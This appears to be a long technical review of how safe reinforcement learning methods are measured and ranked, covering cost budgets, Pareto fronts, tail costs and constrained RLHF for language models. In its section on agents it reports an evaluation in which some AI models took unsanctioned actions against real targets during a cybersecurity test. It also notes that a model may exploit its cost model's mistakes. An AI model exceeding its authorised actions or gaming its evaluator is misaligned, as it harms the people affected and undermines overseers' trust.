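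A results table usually gives one point per method, which can be hard to interpret. On the first level of Point Circle, Tomilin and colleagues measured a return of 114.5 at a cost of 24.7 for CRPO, and 90.5 at 21.8 for the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian. CRPO may be the better algorithm, or it may only have used more of the cost budget. Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian returned only 89.9 at a cost of 25.3, so the difference in cost probably doesn't explain CRPO's higher return. A curve for each method would let readers compare returns at the same cost.

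A measured front contains only policies that someone has trained, so the true front can lie well above it. Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip range, which limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost only went from 24.6 to 24.9. A front drawn with the original setting would have greatly understated the return available at that cost.

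### Retraining at several budgets

The most direct way to draw a tradeoff curve is to train the same algorithm at several cost budgets. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. They report that it adapted to each budget in every environment, and that lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

Theory predicts this shape for the best possible policies. Let $J_R^*(d)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most $d$. A designer could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for a budget of 15 and the best policy for 35. The combination would cost at most 25 on average and earn the average of the two returns. The best policy for a budget of 25 must earn at least as much, so

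$$J_R^*(25) - J_R^*(15) \;\ge\; J_R^*(35) - J_R^*(25).$$

The inequality allows the loss and the gain to be equal, but in the experiment they were far apart around the usual budget.

Trained policies don't always behave as this theory suggests. Tomilin and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian lost return under tighter budgets on all tasks. On Humanoid Height, however, its final policies had costs between 5.5 and 6.4 with a budget of 25, so they would also have satisfied a budget of 15. The loss on that task must therefore come from the training process or from noise between seeds. A lower budget might, for instance, trigger the penalty earlier, while the humanoid is still learning to move.

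Training can break down under very strict cost budgets. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a cost limit of 0 on Safety Gym tasks instead of the usual 25, and reports that Lagrangian methods became unstable and never reached a reasonable return. The paper's own method earned a far higher return with very little cost, so a collapse in return at the strict end of a curve may come from the algorithm rather than the task.

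### Sweeping a fixed penalty weight

Researchers can also subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and repeat training with different weights. Each run then maximizes

$$J_R(\pi) - w\,J_C(\pi),$$

where $w$ is the weight. The weight alone says little about the cost that will result. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with $w = 1$ on the first level of all eight CRAX tasks, and its final cost ranged from 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity to 150.8 on Point Push.

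Plotting the results of a sweep shows how each weight affects return and cost on a given task. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) plots both this way, with the Lagrange multiplier as the weight. A reader can find the smallest multiplier that brings cost within budget and the return at that setting.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sweeps eight penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to set the range of a multiplier that adjusts itself during deployment. The range ends at the largest weight up to which the mean final return stays above 75% of the unpenalized return. For a comparison with a fixed weight, the paper takes the weights in that range whose return isn't clearly below the unpenalized return and picks the one with the lowest violation rate. On the CarGoal task, no weight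 kept enough return to qualify, even though the sweep spanned more than three orders of magnitude, so the experiment used 0.3, which came closest.

Tetteh and Fleming also compare costs between policies with similar returns, which they call comparison at "held return". They set no fixed tolerance, such as 75%, because reward scales differ between tasks. When they tried to control the tail on PointGoal1, the only penalized policies that kept a high return had a multiplier near zero, and their mean costs were far above the budget.

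**Gaps between the weights.** A sweep can miss part of the front however fine the grid is. Consider again the learner that can choose a risky policy with a return of 20 and a cost of 50, or a cautious one with a return of 10 and a cost of 0. Suppose there is also a moderate policy with a return of 14 and a cost of 25. Neither of the others dominates it, so it is on the front. After the penalty, the three policies score

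$$\text{risky: } 20 - 50w, \qquad \text{moderate: } 14 - 25w, \qquad \text{cautious: } 10.$$

The moderate policy beats the cautious one only if $w$ is below 0.16, and beats the risky one only if $w$ is above 0.24. No weight meets both conditions, so the sweep finds only the two extremes. On a plot, the moderate policy lies below the straight line between the extremes, which passes through a return of 15 at a cost of 25. Maximizing a weighted difference never selects a point below such a line. A front with such a dent is called non-convex.

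Mixing policies fills in the dent. Using the risky and the cautious policy equally often gives a mean cost of 25 and a mean return of 15, as before, so the mixture dominates the moderate policy. Other proportions give every other point on the line. A related fact is that CMDPs have no duality gap, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites to justify Lagrangian methods. It means that

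$$\max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\,\big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big].$$

In the example with $d = 25$, the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 0.2$, where both extremes score 15, the same as the mixture's return. Without mixtures, the best policy within budget would earn only 14. Because the extremes tie at $\lambda = 0.2$, that weight doesn't determine how often to use each one.

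Mixtures do well on expected cost and badly on tail cost. Half of the mixture's episodes cost 50, so it has the same tail cost as the risky policy, 50, but earns a lower return. If the moderate policy costs 25 in every episode, its tail cost is 25 and it stays on the front. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticize mean-cost constraints because the optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. For example, using policy C in two thirds of episodes and policy B in the rest gives a mean cost of exactly 25 and a return of 19.3, higher than B's, but this mixture exceeds the budget in 68% of its episodes and has a tail cost of 75.

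Mixing two bad policies is also a poor substitute for training a good one. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of a PPO version of Sauté RL, which lets the agent observe its remaining budget. Raising the budget's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the cost on Point Goal from 93.6 to 0.2, but it also lowered the return from 34.6 to −0.6. A designer could average a cost of 25 by using the 0.99 policy in 27% of episodes and the 0.999 policy in the rest, but the average return would be about 8.7. In the same experiments, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.5 at a cost of 24.5.

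### Policies that take the budget as an input

Drawing a tradeoff curve by retraining requires a separate run for each point. Some recent methods instead train one policy that receives the cost budget as an input, so the operator can change the budget after training.

In Moghimi and Ávila Pires' method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30. The agent observes the remaining budget, which shrinks with each cost it incurs. A Lagrangian penalty, weighted according to the starting budget $b$, pushes the expected cost above budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - b)]$, toward zero. Requiring this excess to be zero is stricter than limiting the mean cost to $b$.

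The experiments included UCP at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, with five seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed. They also included variants trained to constrain the mean instead of the excess, and variants that need separate training for each budget. The results below are for a budget of 25 on CarGoal1, a task in which a wheeled robot drives to goals among hazards.

| Constraint | Training | Return | Mean cost | Over-budget rate | Mean cost of over-budget episodes |
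|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (UCP) | One policy for all budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess | One policy per budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean | One policy for all budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Mean | One policy per budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

Of these four policies, only the mean-constrained policy for all budgets is dominated, because the mean-constrained policy for a single budget has a higher return and a lower cost. Dominance therefore doesn't establish Moghimi and Ávila Pires's conclusion that UCP has the best balance between return and cost. The usual rule of picking the highest return within budget would select the single-budget policy. Preferring UCP means accepting 3.5 less return to get far fewer episodes over budget, which seems sensible but is a judgment about how much violations matter.

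Tetteh and Fleming's experiments left open whether navigation policies can combine a high return with a safe tail. The method in the second row did so, or very nearly did, on CarGoal1, which they didn't test but which resembles their tasks. Its return was 30.1, and only 0.7% of its episodes exceeded the budget of 25. Even if all the other episodes in the worst tenth cost exactly 25, its tail cost would be 25.6.

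One of the comparisons with other algorithms gave UCP an advantage. On tasks with a speed limit, Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the best of the four input budgets for each task after training, from those that kept the measured cost below 25. They argue that users would adjust the budget in the same way, but this gave UCP four chances to find a good policy. The advantage was probably small, since changing the budget had little effect on return in most of those tasks.

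A policy can also take a separate budget for each kind of harm, which turns the front into a surface. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested this on CarGoal2 with budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three budgets at 15, the return was 14.15 and the total cost 12.45. With 25 for hazards, 25 for moving vases and 0 for touching them, the return was 13.30 and the total cost 19.25, so the equal budgets dominate. With all three at zero, the robot still had a total cost of 4.30 and a return of −0.33, so a front should plot the measured cost rather than the input budget, which is only a target.

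Offline methods can miss the target by more, because they depend on the behavior in their data. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RCDT, a transformer that predicts actions from recent history, a target return and a target cost. It also proves an upper bound on how far the results of this kind of model can be from the targets. The bound grows as the requested combination of return and cost becomes rarer in the data, and is about ten times as large if one episode in 1,000 has that combination instead of one in 100. Asking for a high return at a low cost may therefore fail when few episodes in the data have both.

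### Averaging over several budgets

Bai and colleagues evaluate each method at budgets of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gym tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for two other groups of tasks. They divide the policy's cost by each budget, average the three ratios, and call the method safe on a task if the average is below 1. RCDT was safe on 29 of 34 tasks. RCDT and a few other methods train one policy per dataset for all three budgets, while the rest train a new model for each budget.

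The averaging step lets a generous budget make up for a violated strict one. Suppose a policy ignores the budget and always costs 32. Its ratios are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.93, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest budget by 60%. For any constant cost $c$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{c}{20} + \frac{c}{40} + \frac{c}{80}\right) = \frac{7c}{240},$$

which is below 1 whenever $c$ is below about 34.3.

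Behavior cloning, which imitates the data and ignores costs, produced such a policy on PointGoal1. It had an average ratio of 0.95 and counted as safe. Because it uses the same policy at every budget, its cost must have been about 32.6, well above the strictest budget of 20. By the same calculation, it also exceeded that budget on three other tasks where it counted as safe.

RCDT's behavior does depend on the budget, so its averages can't show which budgets it met. An average below 1 guarantees only that no single ratio reached 3, so a policy with a budget of 20 could still have cost almost 60. Nine of RCDT's 29 safe results lie between 0.95 and 0.99, where even a small difference between the three ratios would mean that it exceeded at least one budget. Averaging again over tasks hides more violations. RCDT's average for Safety Gym is 0.95, although its ratios on four of the 17 tasks were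 between 1.62 and 2.46. Reporting the largest of the three ratios for each task would show whether a policy exceeded any budget. The policy that always costs 32, for example, would score 1.6.

Average cost ratios can also hide large variation at a single budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which introduces another offline method that takes the budget as an input, reports a cost ratio of 0.79 ± 2.10 for one version of the method on PointButton1. Costs can't be negative, so if 2.10 is a standard deviation, at least one of the averaged values must be more than five times the limit.

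### Single-number summaries

Researchers who want one score per method have to combine return and cost. Four common kinds of summary do this under different assumptions.

Hypervolume measures the area that a front dominates, up to a reference point with a deliberately bad return and cost. For a single policy, it is

$$(c_{\text{ref}} - J_C)\,(J_R - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $c_{\text{ref}}$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are the cost and return of the reference point. For several policies, it is the area of the combined region, counting overlaps once. If the reference point has a cost of 50 and a return of 0, B scores 630, C scores 400, and the two together score 670.

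A weighted difference, $J_R - wJ_C$, weights every unit of cost equally, so going from a cost of 0 to 1 counts as much as going from 100 to 101. Successes per violation is the number of goals reached divided by the number of violations. A safe goal rate is, broadly, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and stays within budget. The table applies all four to the example, treating return as the number of goals reached and each unsafe step as one violation.

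| Summary | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, reference cost 50 | 450 | 630 | 400 | B |
| Hypervolume, reference cost 200 | 2,700 | 3,330 | 3,400 | C |
| Return minus 0.1 × cost | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | C |
| Return minus 1 × cost | −5 | 3 | −10 | B |
| Successes per violation | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.67 | B |
| Safe goal rate, budget 25 | 100% | 95% | 0% | A |

The reference point in hypervolume determines whether B or C wins. A high reference cost makes the difference between costs of 15 and 30 relatively smaller, so return matters more. B wins if the reference cost is below 165, and C wins if it is above. With a reference cost of 25, policies over the usual budget would add nothing to the score.

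An agent that does very little can still have a high number of successes per violation. An agent that reaches one goal per episode and has one violation every ten episodes scores 10, more than eight times B's score. An agent with no violations has no defined score, however many goals it reaches.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* proposes a Safe Goal Count and an Average Safe Goal Rate, and argues that a single interpretable number avoids the need to balance several objectives. But when such a measure depends on a budget, choosing the budget still means balancing those objectives. In the table, policy A has the highest safe goal rate with a budget of 25, but all three policies would have a rate of at least 95% with a budget of 30. Like the over-budget rate, the safe goal rate ignores the size of any excess, and it gives no credit for reaching more goals.

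### A threshold or a front

Ray and colleagues considered multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats return and cost as separate goals without fixing a limit on either. They accept that it meets their main demand, which is to keep the task separate from the safety requirements. They prefer constraints because a cost budget can represent the point at which an agent is safe enough, and the multi-objective approach has no standard equivalent.

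Proponents of multi-objective methods reply that the choice of budget is itself disputed, and that a Pareto front shows how much return is achievable at each budget. This is convincing for benchmarks, where a budget of 25 doesn't correspond to any known level of harm. Moghimi and Ávila Pires similarly point out that seeing how much return each increase in budget adds can help users choose one. Tomilin and colleagues note that acceptable limits vary widely between applications, and contrast self-driving cars, where perfect safety may be impossible, with nuclear reactor control, which tolerates no error.

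Ray and colleagues' argument is stronger when the limit has an external source, such as a motor that burns out above a certain temperature. Any return available above that temperature is irrelevant, and plotting a front would only encourage people to consider it. A front also doesn't settle which policy to deploy, since it may include both an agent that does nothing and causes no harm and one that gets a high return but is constantly unsafe. Benchmark papers can avoid most of the conflict by plotting the front and marking the budget on it.

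Drawing a front takes much less computation when the policy takes the budget as an input, because the policy doesn't have to be retrained for each budget. But an operator can then raise the budget just as easily to get more return, so a safety test at a budget of 5 is no evidence about how safe the same policy is at 25.

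## Expected cost and harm rates in training language models

Researchers also use the mean-cost constraint to train language models. The policy is the language model, and an episode is one response to one prompt. Each step adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A second network, the cost model, assigns the finished response a single harmfulness score, which serves as the episodic cost. Unlike the costs in earlier sections, this score can be negative. A response counts as harmful if its score is above zero and as safe otherwise.

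### Safe RLHF

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a network learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the network scores highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a crime is harmless but doesn't help the person asking.

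In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response as safe or harmful based on 14 categories of harm. The researchers then trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

Ideally, every response $y$ to every prompt $x$ would have $C(x,y) \le 0$. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

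$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

The average covers prompts and the model's possible responses. The paper writes the limit as $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$, so its $d$ has the opposite sign. The training algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian.

"Safe RLHF" applied its method in three successive rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers. The second and third rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harm. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round.

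### Safety compensation

When costs are averaged, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In the invented example below, three models each answer the same four prompts, and the limit on average cost is zero.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
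|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on prompt 1 | −12 | −2 | 1 |
| Cost on prompt 2 | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| Cost on prompt 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cost on prompt 4 | 8 | −1 | −11 |
| Mean cost | −3 | −1.25 | −2 |
| Share of harmful responses | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Mean of max(0, cost) | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

All three models satisfy the constraint, but Y, the only one that is never harmful, has the highest mean cost. If the designer tightens the limit to a mean of at most −2, Y fails, while X and Z still pass even though they are sometimes harmful.

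A limit of zero prevented this kind of offsetting in the robot benchmarks, but it doesn't help when costs can be negative. The way the cost model learns makes the problem worse. Part of its training treats the cost as a measure of how likely a crowdworker is to label the response harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}.$$

By this formula, lowering a response's cost from −5 to −15 only slightly reduces the probability of a harmful label, from 0.7% to almost zero. But it lowers the total cost by 10, enough to offset another response's cost rising from −5 to 5, where the probability of a harmful label is 99.3%.

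Whether a model meets the constraint can also depend on the choice of prompts. Peng and colleagues built three sets of prompts and tested the same Alpaca-7B model on each. It broke the constraint on the first set, nearly met it on the second and met it on the third, yet nearly half of its responses on that third set were still unsafe.

### Penalizing only the harmful responses

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with $\max(0, C)$ before averaging. As with cumulative excess, safe responses then can't offset harmful ones. If the average is zero, every response the model has any chance of producing is safe.

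In each training batch, RePO separates the safe responses from the unsafe ones. It trains for helpfulness alone on the safe responses, and for both helpfulness and lower cost on the unsafe ones. The penalty weight grows whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps without reinforcement learning. They scored the responses with a cost model and, on a mostly different set of prompts, with GPT-4o.

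| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Harmful, by cost model | Harmful, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
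| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Safe RLHF's result with Llama3.2-3B clearly shows compensation, in which low costs on some responses offset high costs on others. The mean cost was far below the limit of zero, yet nearly a quarter of the responses were harmful according to the same cost model.

RePO produced the fewest harmful responses according to both judges, but it didn't reach its target of zero. With Llama3.2-3B, its learning rate for the language model was two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's, so some of its gain over Safe RLHF may have come from that setting. Peng and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone.

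Requirements other than harmlessness can also apply to each prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which fine-tunes models on examples instead of using reinforcement learning, limits the probability of refusing each safe prompt. If the limit applied only to the average, a model could always refuse certain safe prompts as long as it rarely refused the rest.

### High-confidence limits

A measured average can be below the limit by luck, whether or not it hides harmful responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts, train the model on the others, and accept it only if

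$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le d.$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of cost over the $m$ reserved prompts, and $t$ is a value from Student's t distribution that depends on $m$ and on the accepted risk of error, $\delta$. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model. Training uses a stricter version of the constraint to make failure less likely.

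With $\delta$ = 10%, none of 30 trials returned a model over the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent trials. However, these trials drew their training data from the same pool, so they weren't fully independent. Every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects unsafe models.

Another experiment used 4,000 reserved prompts and five limits on mean cost. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial.

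HC-RLHF makes the estimate of the mean cost more reliable, but it doesn't prevent safety compensation. Suppose model X answered 4,000 prompts with the same mix of costs as in the example. Its mean cost would be −3 with a standard error of 0.12, so it would easily pass the test even though a quarter of its responses were harmful.

The same statistical approach can limit the harm rate directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that these methods let a designer set a limit on the probability of causing harm, such as 5%. Scoring each reserved response as 1 if harmful and 0 if safe would make the test check whether that probability is within the limit, and model X would fail.

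### Limits on the worst responses

Another group of methods constrains the distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model with the model it started from, the reference, at every quantile of cost. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the $q$-quantile of cost, $w$ sets how much each quantile matters and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Weights that apply only to the highest costs target CVaR, the average over the worst responses.

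With equal weights, this constraint permits another form of compensation, because it adds up the improvements and ignores quantiles that got worse. In the experiments, $\kappa$ was 10, which a model could reach by lowering costs by 20 in the safer half of the distribution and raising them by 20 in the other half. Chittepu and colleagues (2026) guarantee a safer model only if no quantile that carries weight got worse, but they report that these cost increases typically shrink toward zero during training.

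They trained Qwen2.5-3B on preference data from *BeaverTails* (2023), using three seeds and several choices of weights. The table gives the share of responses the cost model classed as harmful, along with results on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. For HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

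| Method | Harmful responses | Mean cost compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 7% | – | – |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 3% | Higher | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 4% | No clear difference | 28.0% and 19.9% |
| RAD, equal weights | 8% | No clear difference | 38.0% and 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 12% | Higher | 39.6% and 31.8% |

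The version with CVaR weights had fewer than half as many harmful responses as Safe RLHF despite its higher mean cost, so ranking by mean cost alone would have placed it below Safe RLHF. The reduction in harm came with less helpful responses, as measured by the reward model. Its small lead on HarmBench is well within the variation between seeds.

CVaR can also apply to reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a model to improve its lowest-reward responses. If the reward mostly measures helpfulness, those responses may be useless rather than harmful.

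Compensation can even happen within a single response if each token has its own cost, because harmless text at the end lowers the average. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training small models to reason, therefore uses the highest average cost over any opening stretch of the response:

$$S = \max_{\tau \le T}\ \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} C_t.$$

Harmless tokens lower this value only if they come before the costly ones. Suppose ten tokens in a 100-token response have a cost of 1 each and the rest have a cost of 0. If the ten come first, $S$ is 1, but if they come last, it is only 0.1. The measure therefore works poorly for a response that starts harmlessly and ends with dangerous instructions.

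### Who decides what is harmful

Judging responses with the cost model takes little compute, but the language model may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and evaluation, so they also used GPT-4o as a judge. The two judges ranked the baselines differently. With Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF had fewer harmful responses than SACPO according to the cost model, but more according to GPT-4o. The judges mostly scored responses to different prompts, so either the judges or the prompts could explain the reversal.

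GPT-4o's scores also mixed safety with helpfulness. Its instructions were to give higher scores to responses that followed the user's request, and a response counted as safe only if it scored above 5 out of 10. A curt refusal could therefore lose points for being unhelpful.

Cost models often misclassify individual responses. Dai and colleagues' model, trained on data from all three rounds, matched the crowdworkers' safety labels 85.83% of the time. If a paper reports that a cost model classifies 4% of responses as harmful, the model's error rate could easily be higher than 4%.

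The data must also determine the zero point that separates safe from harmful. Dai and colleagues set it with safety labels, but Chittepu and colleagues (2025) trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged, yet it could turn many "safe" responses into "harmful" ones. Harm rates from such a model are useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how often people would object.

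Human judgment is the most direct measure of harm, but crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' data agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time. Harm rates based on human judgment also depend on the prompts, so the fall from 53.08% to 2.45% applies to an evaluation set built largely around safety, not to everyday use.

Pairwise comparisons need no threshold, but they give only relative results. A model can win every comparison on harmlessness and still be harmful every time, if the other model is worse.

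### Counts and rates for agents

Safe RLHF was designed for single responses. A language model that works as an agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, so the run can include several violations, as in the robot benchmarks.

The measured harm rate can depend heavily on whether we count unsanctioned actions or the runs in which they occur. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, in 10 of the runs.

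| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | – | 19 |
| Average per run | 19 / 122 | 0.16 |
| Share of runs with at least one | 10 / 122 | 8% |
| Average per affected run | 19 / 10 | 1.9 |

The average would be 0.16 actions per run whether all 19 actions happened in one run or in 19 different runs, but the share of affected runs would be below 1% in the first case and 16% in the second. The average is more useful if each action does separate harm, while the share of runs matters more if one action is enough to cause an incident.

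The pooled rates also hide differences between models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. Business Standard doesn't give the number of runs per model, so readers can't calculate a rate for each. If the runs were divided evenly, Claude Mythos 5 averaged about one action per run, six times the pooled average.

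## How the choice of measure and threshold changes rankings

Any of the three policies in the worked example can rank first, depending on the measure and limit. The table below shows, for several measures and limits, which policy has the highest return among those within the limit. Policy A has a return of 15, B has 18 and C has 20.

| Limit | Policies within the limit | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 18 | B | B |
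| Mean cost at most 25 | A, B | B |
| Mean cost at most 35 | A, B, C | C |
| Tail cost at most 25 | A | A |
| Tail cost at most 35 | A, C | C |
| At most 5% of episodes with an unsafe step | B | B |

With a limit of 25, switching from mean cost to tail cost makes A the winner instead of B, because B's five bad episodes raise its mean cost to only 15 but its tail cost to 150. Raising the limit on mean cost from 25 to 35 makes C the winner, because C's mean cost is 30. Lowering the limit from 25 to 18 excludes A, which already ranked behind B, so B still wins.

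A can't win under any limit on mean cost. B has a higher return and a lower mean cost, so any limit that admits A also admits B. Similarly, B can't win under any limit on tail cost, because C has a higher return and a lower tail cost. A designer who thinks A is the right choice therefore has to change the measure rather than the limit.

### The 2019 Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym tasks with three seeds each. The scores below are averages relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 on each measure. They warned that their hand-tuning might not show each algorithm at its best. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

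| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Whenever one algorithm had a higher return than another, it also had a higher cost rate, so no algorithm dominates another on those two measures. CPO had more than three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian, but its violation was more than twenty times as large. Subtracting violation from return gives PPO-Lagrangian a narrow lead, 0.214 to 0.191. If violation counted for 10% less, CPO would lead by 0.250 to 0.217.

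Ray and colleagues avoided choosing such a weight by ranking methods first on constraint satisfaction, then on dominance in return and cost rate. The first step puts CPO below both Lagrangian methods, whatever its return.

The first step needs some tolerance. Violation scores can't be negative, so a single run over budget makes the average positive, and all five algorithms would fail a test that required an average of zero. Ray and colleagues allow for noise but don't specify how much. Both Lagrangian methods would pass with a tolerance of 0.03, but only TRPO-Lagrangian would pass with 0.02.

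The second step often leaves two algorithms unranked. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and a lower final violation than PPO-Lagrangian, but it also had a higher cost rate during training, so neither dominates. On a set of six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with little computing power, TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. But with three seeds, a 0.001 difference in cost rate is meaningless.

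Ranking safe algorithms first can also favor one that has learned nothing. On the six tasks with the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalized return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021, while CPO had a return of 0.552 and a violation of 1.065. PPO-Lagrangian ranks higher. That is reasonable if the alternative is an unsafe robot, but neither algorithm produced a policy anyone would want to use. With the simpler Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return at about half the cost rate. Without the step that puts safe algorithms first, CPO would have dominated PPO there.

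### Why CPO did worse than in 2017

This poor result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, where it did better than a Lagrangian method. In the 2019 experiments, the Lagrangian methods stayed within the budget more reliably than CPO.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, and infer that Safety Gym's tasks are harder than those on which CPO had been tested before. Such errors hurt CPO more than Lagrangian methods, perhaps because the two set their penalties differently. CPO calculates a new penalty at every update from its predictions of return and cost. If those predictions consistently underestimate how much an update will raise the cost, the error can recur indefinitely. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty weight while the measured cost is over budget, so it eventually compensates for such errors.

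The algorithm also differed. The 2017 version of CPO added a learned prediction of failures to the cost during training, which made the constraint stricter than the one being scored. Ray and colleagues left this predictor out. They don't name the omission as a cause of the poor result, but it could well have contributed. Because the tasks and the algorithm changed together, we can't tell from the two papers how much each change mattered.

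Later work supports the 2019 finding. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained CPO for 10 million steps on two Safety Gym tasks, and it exceeded the budget on both. Joshua Achiam, who led the 2017 paper, also worked on the 2019 comparison. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he recalls that Safety Gym revealed "the limits of CPO" and led him to work on PID Lagrangian methods instead.

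CPO's results vary between experiments. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on PointGoal1, it was the only one of five algorithms whose mean cost was within budget, but it ranked fourth by tail cost and had the lowest return. In 2019 experiments on the Point tasks, CPO had high returns but excessive cost. A ranking of CPO therefore applies to a particular implementation and training setup.

The 2022 study also shows how the choice of average can change which policies pass. It evaluated the final policies of three Lagrangian methods by their median episodic cost, which was below the budget of 25, but reported that about half of their episodes were still unsafe. A policy can pass a median test even if nearly half its episodes far exceed the budget. If 51 episodes have a cost of 20 and 49 have a cost of 300, the median is 20 and the mean is about 157.

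### Counting wins in CRAX

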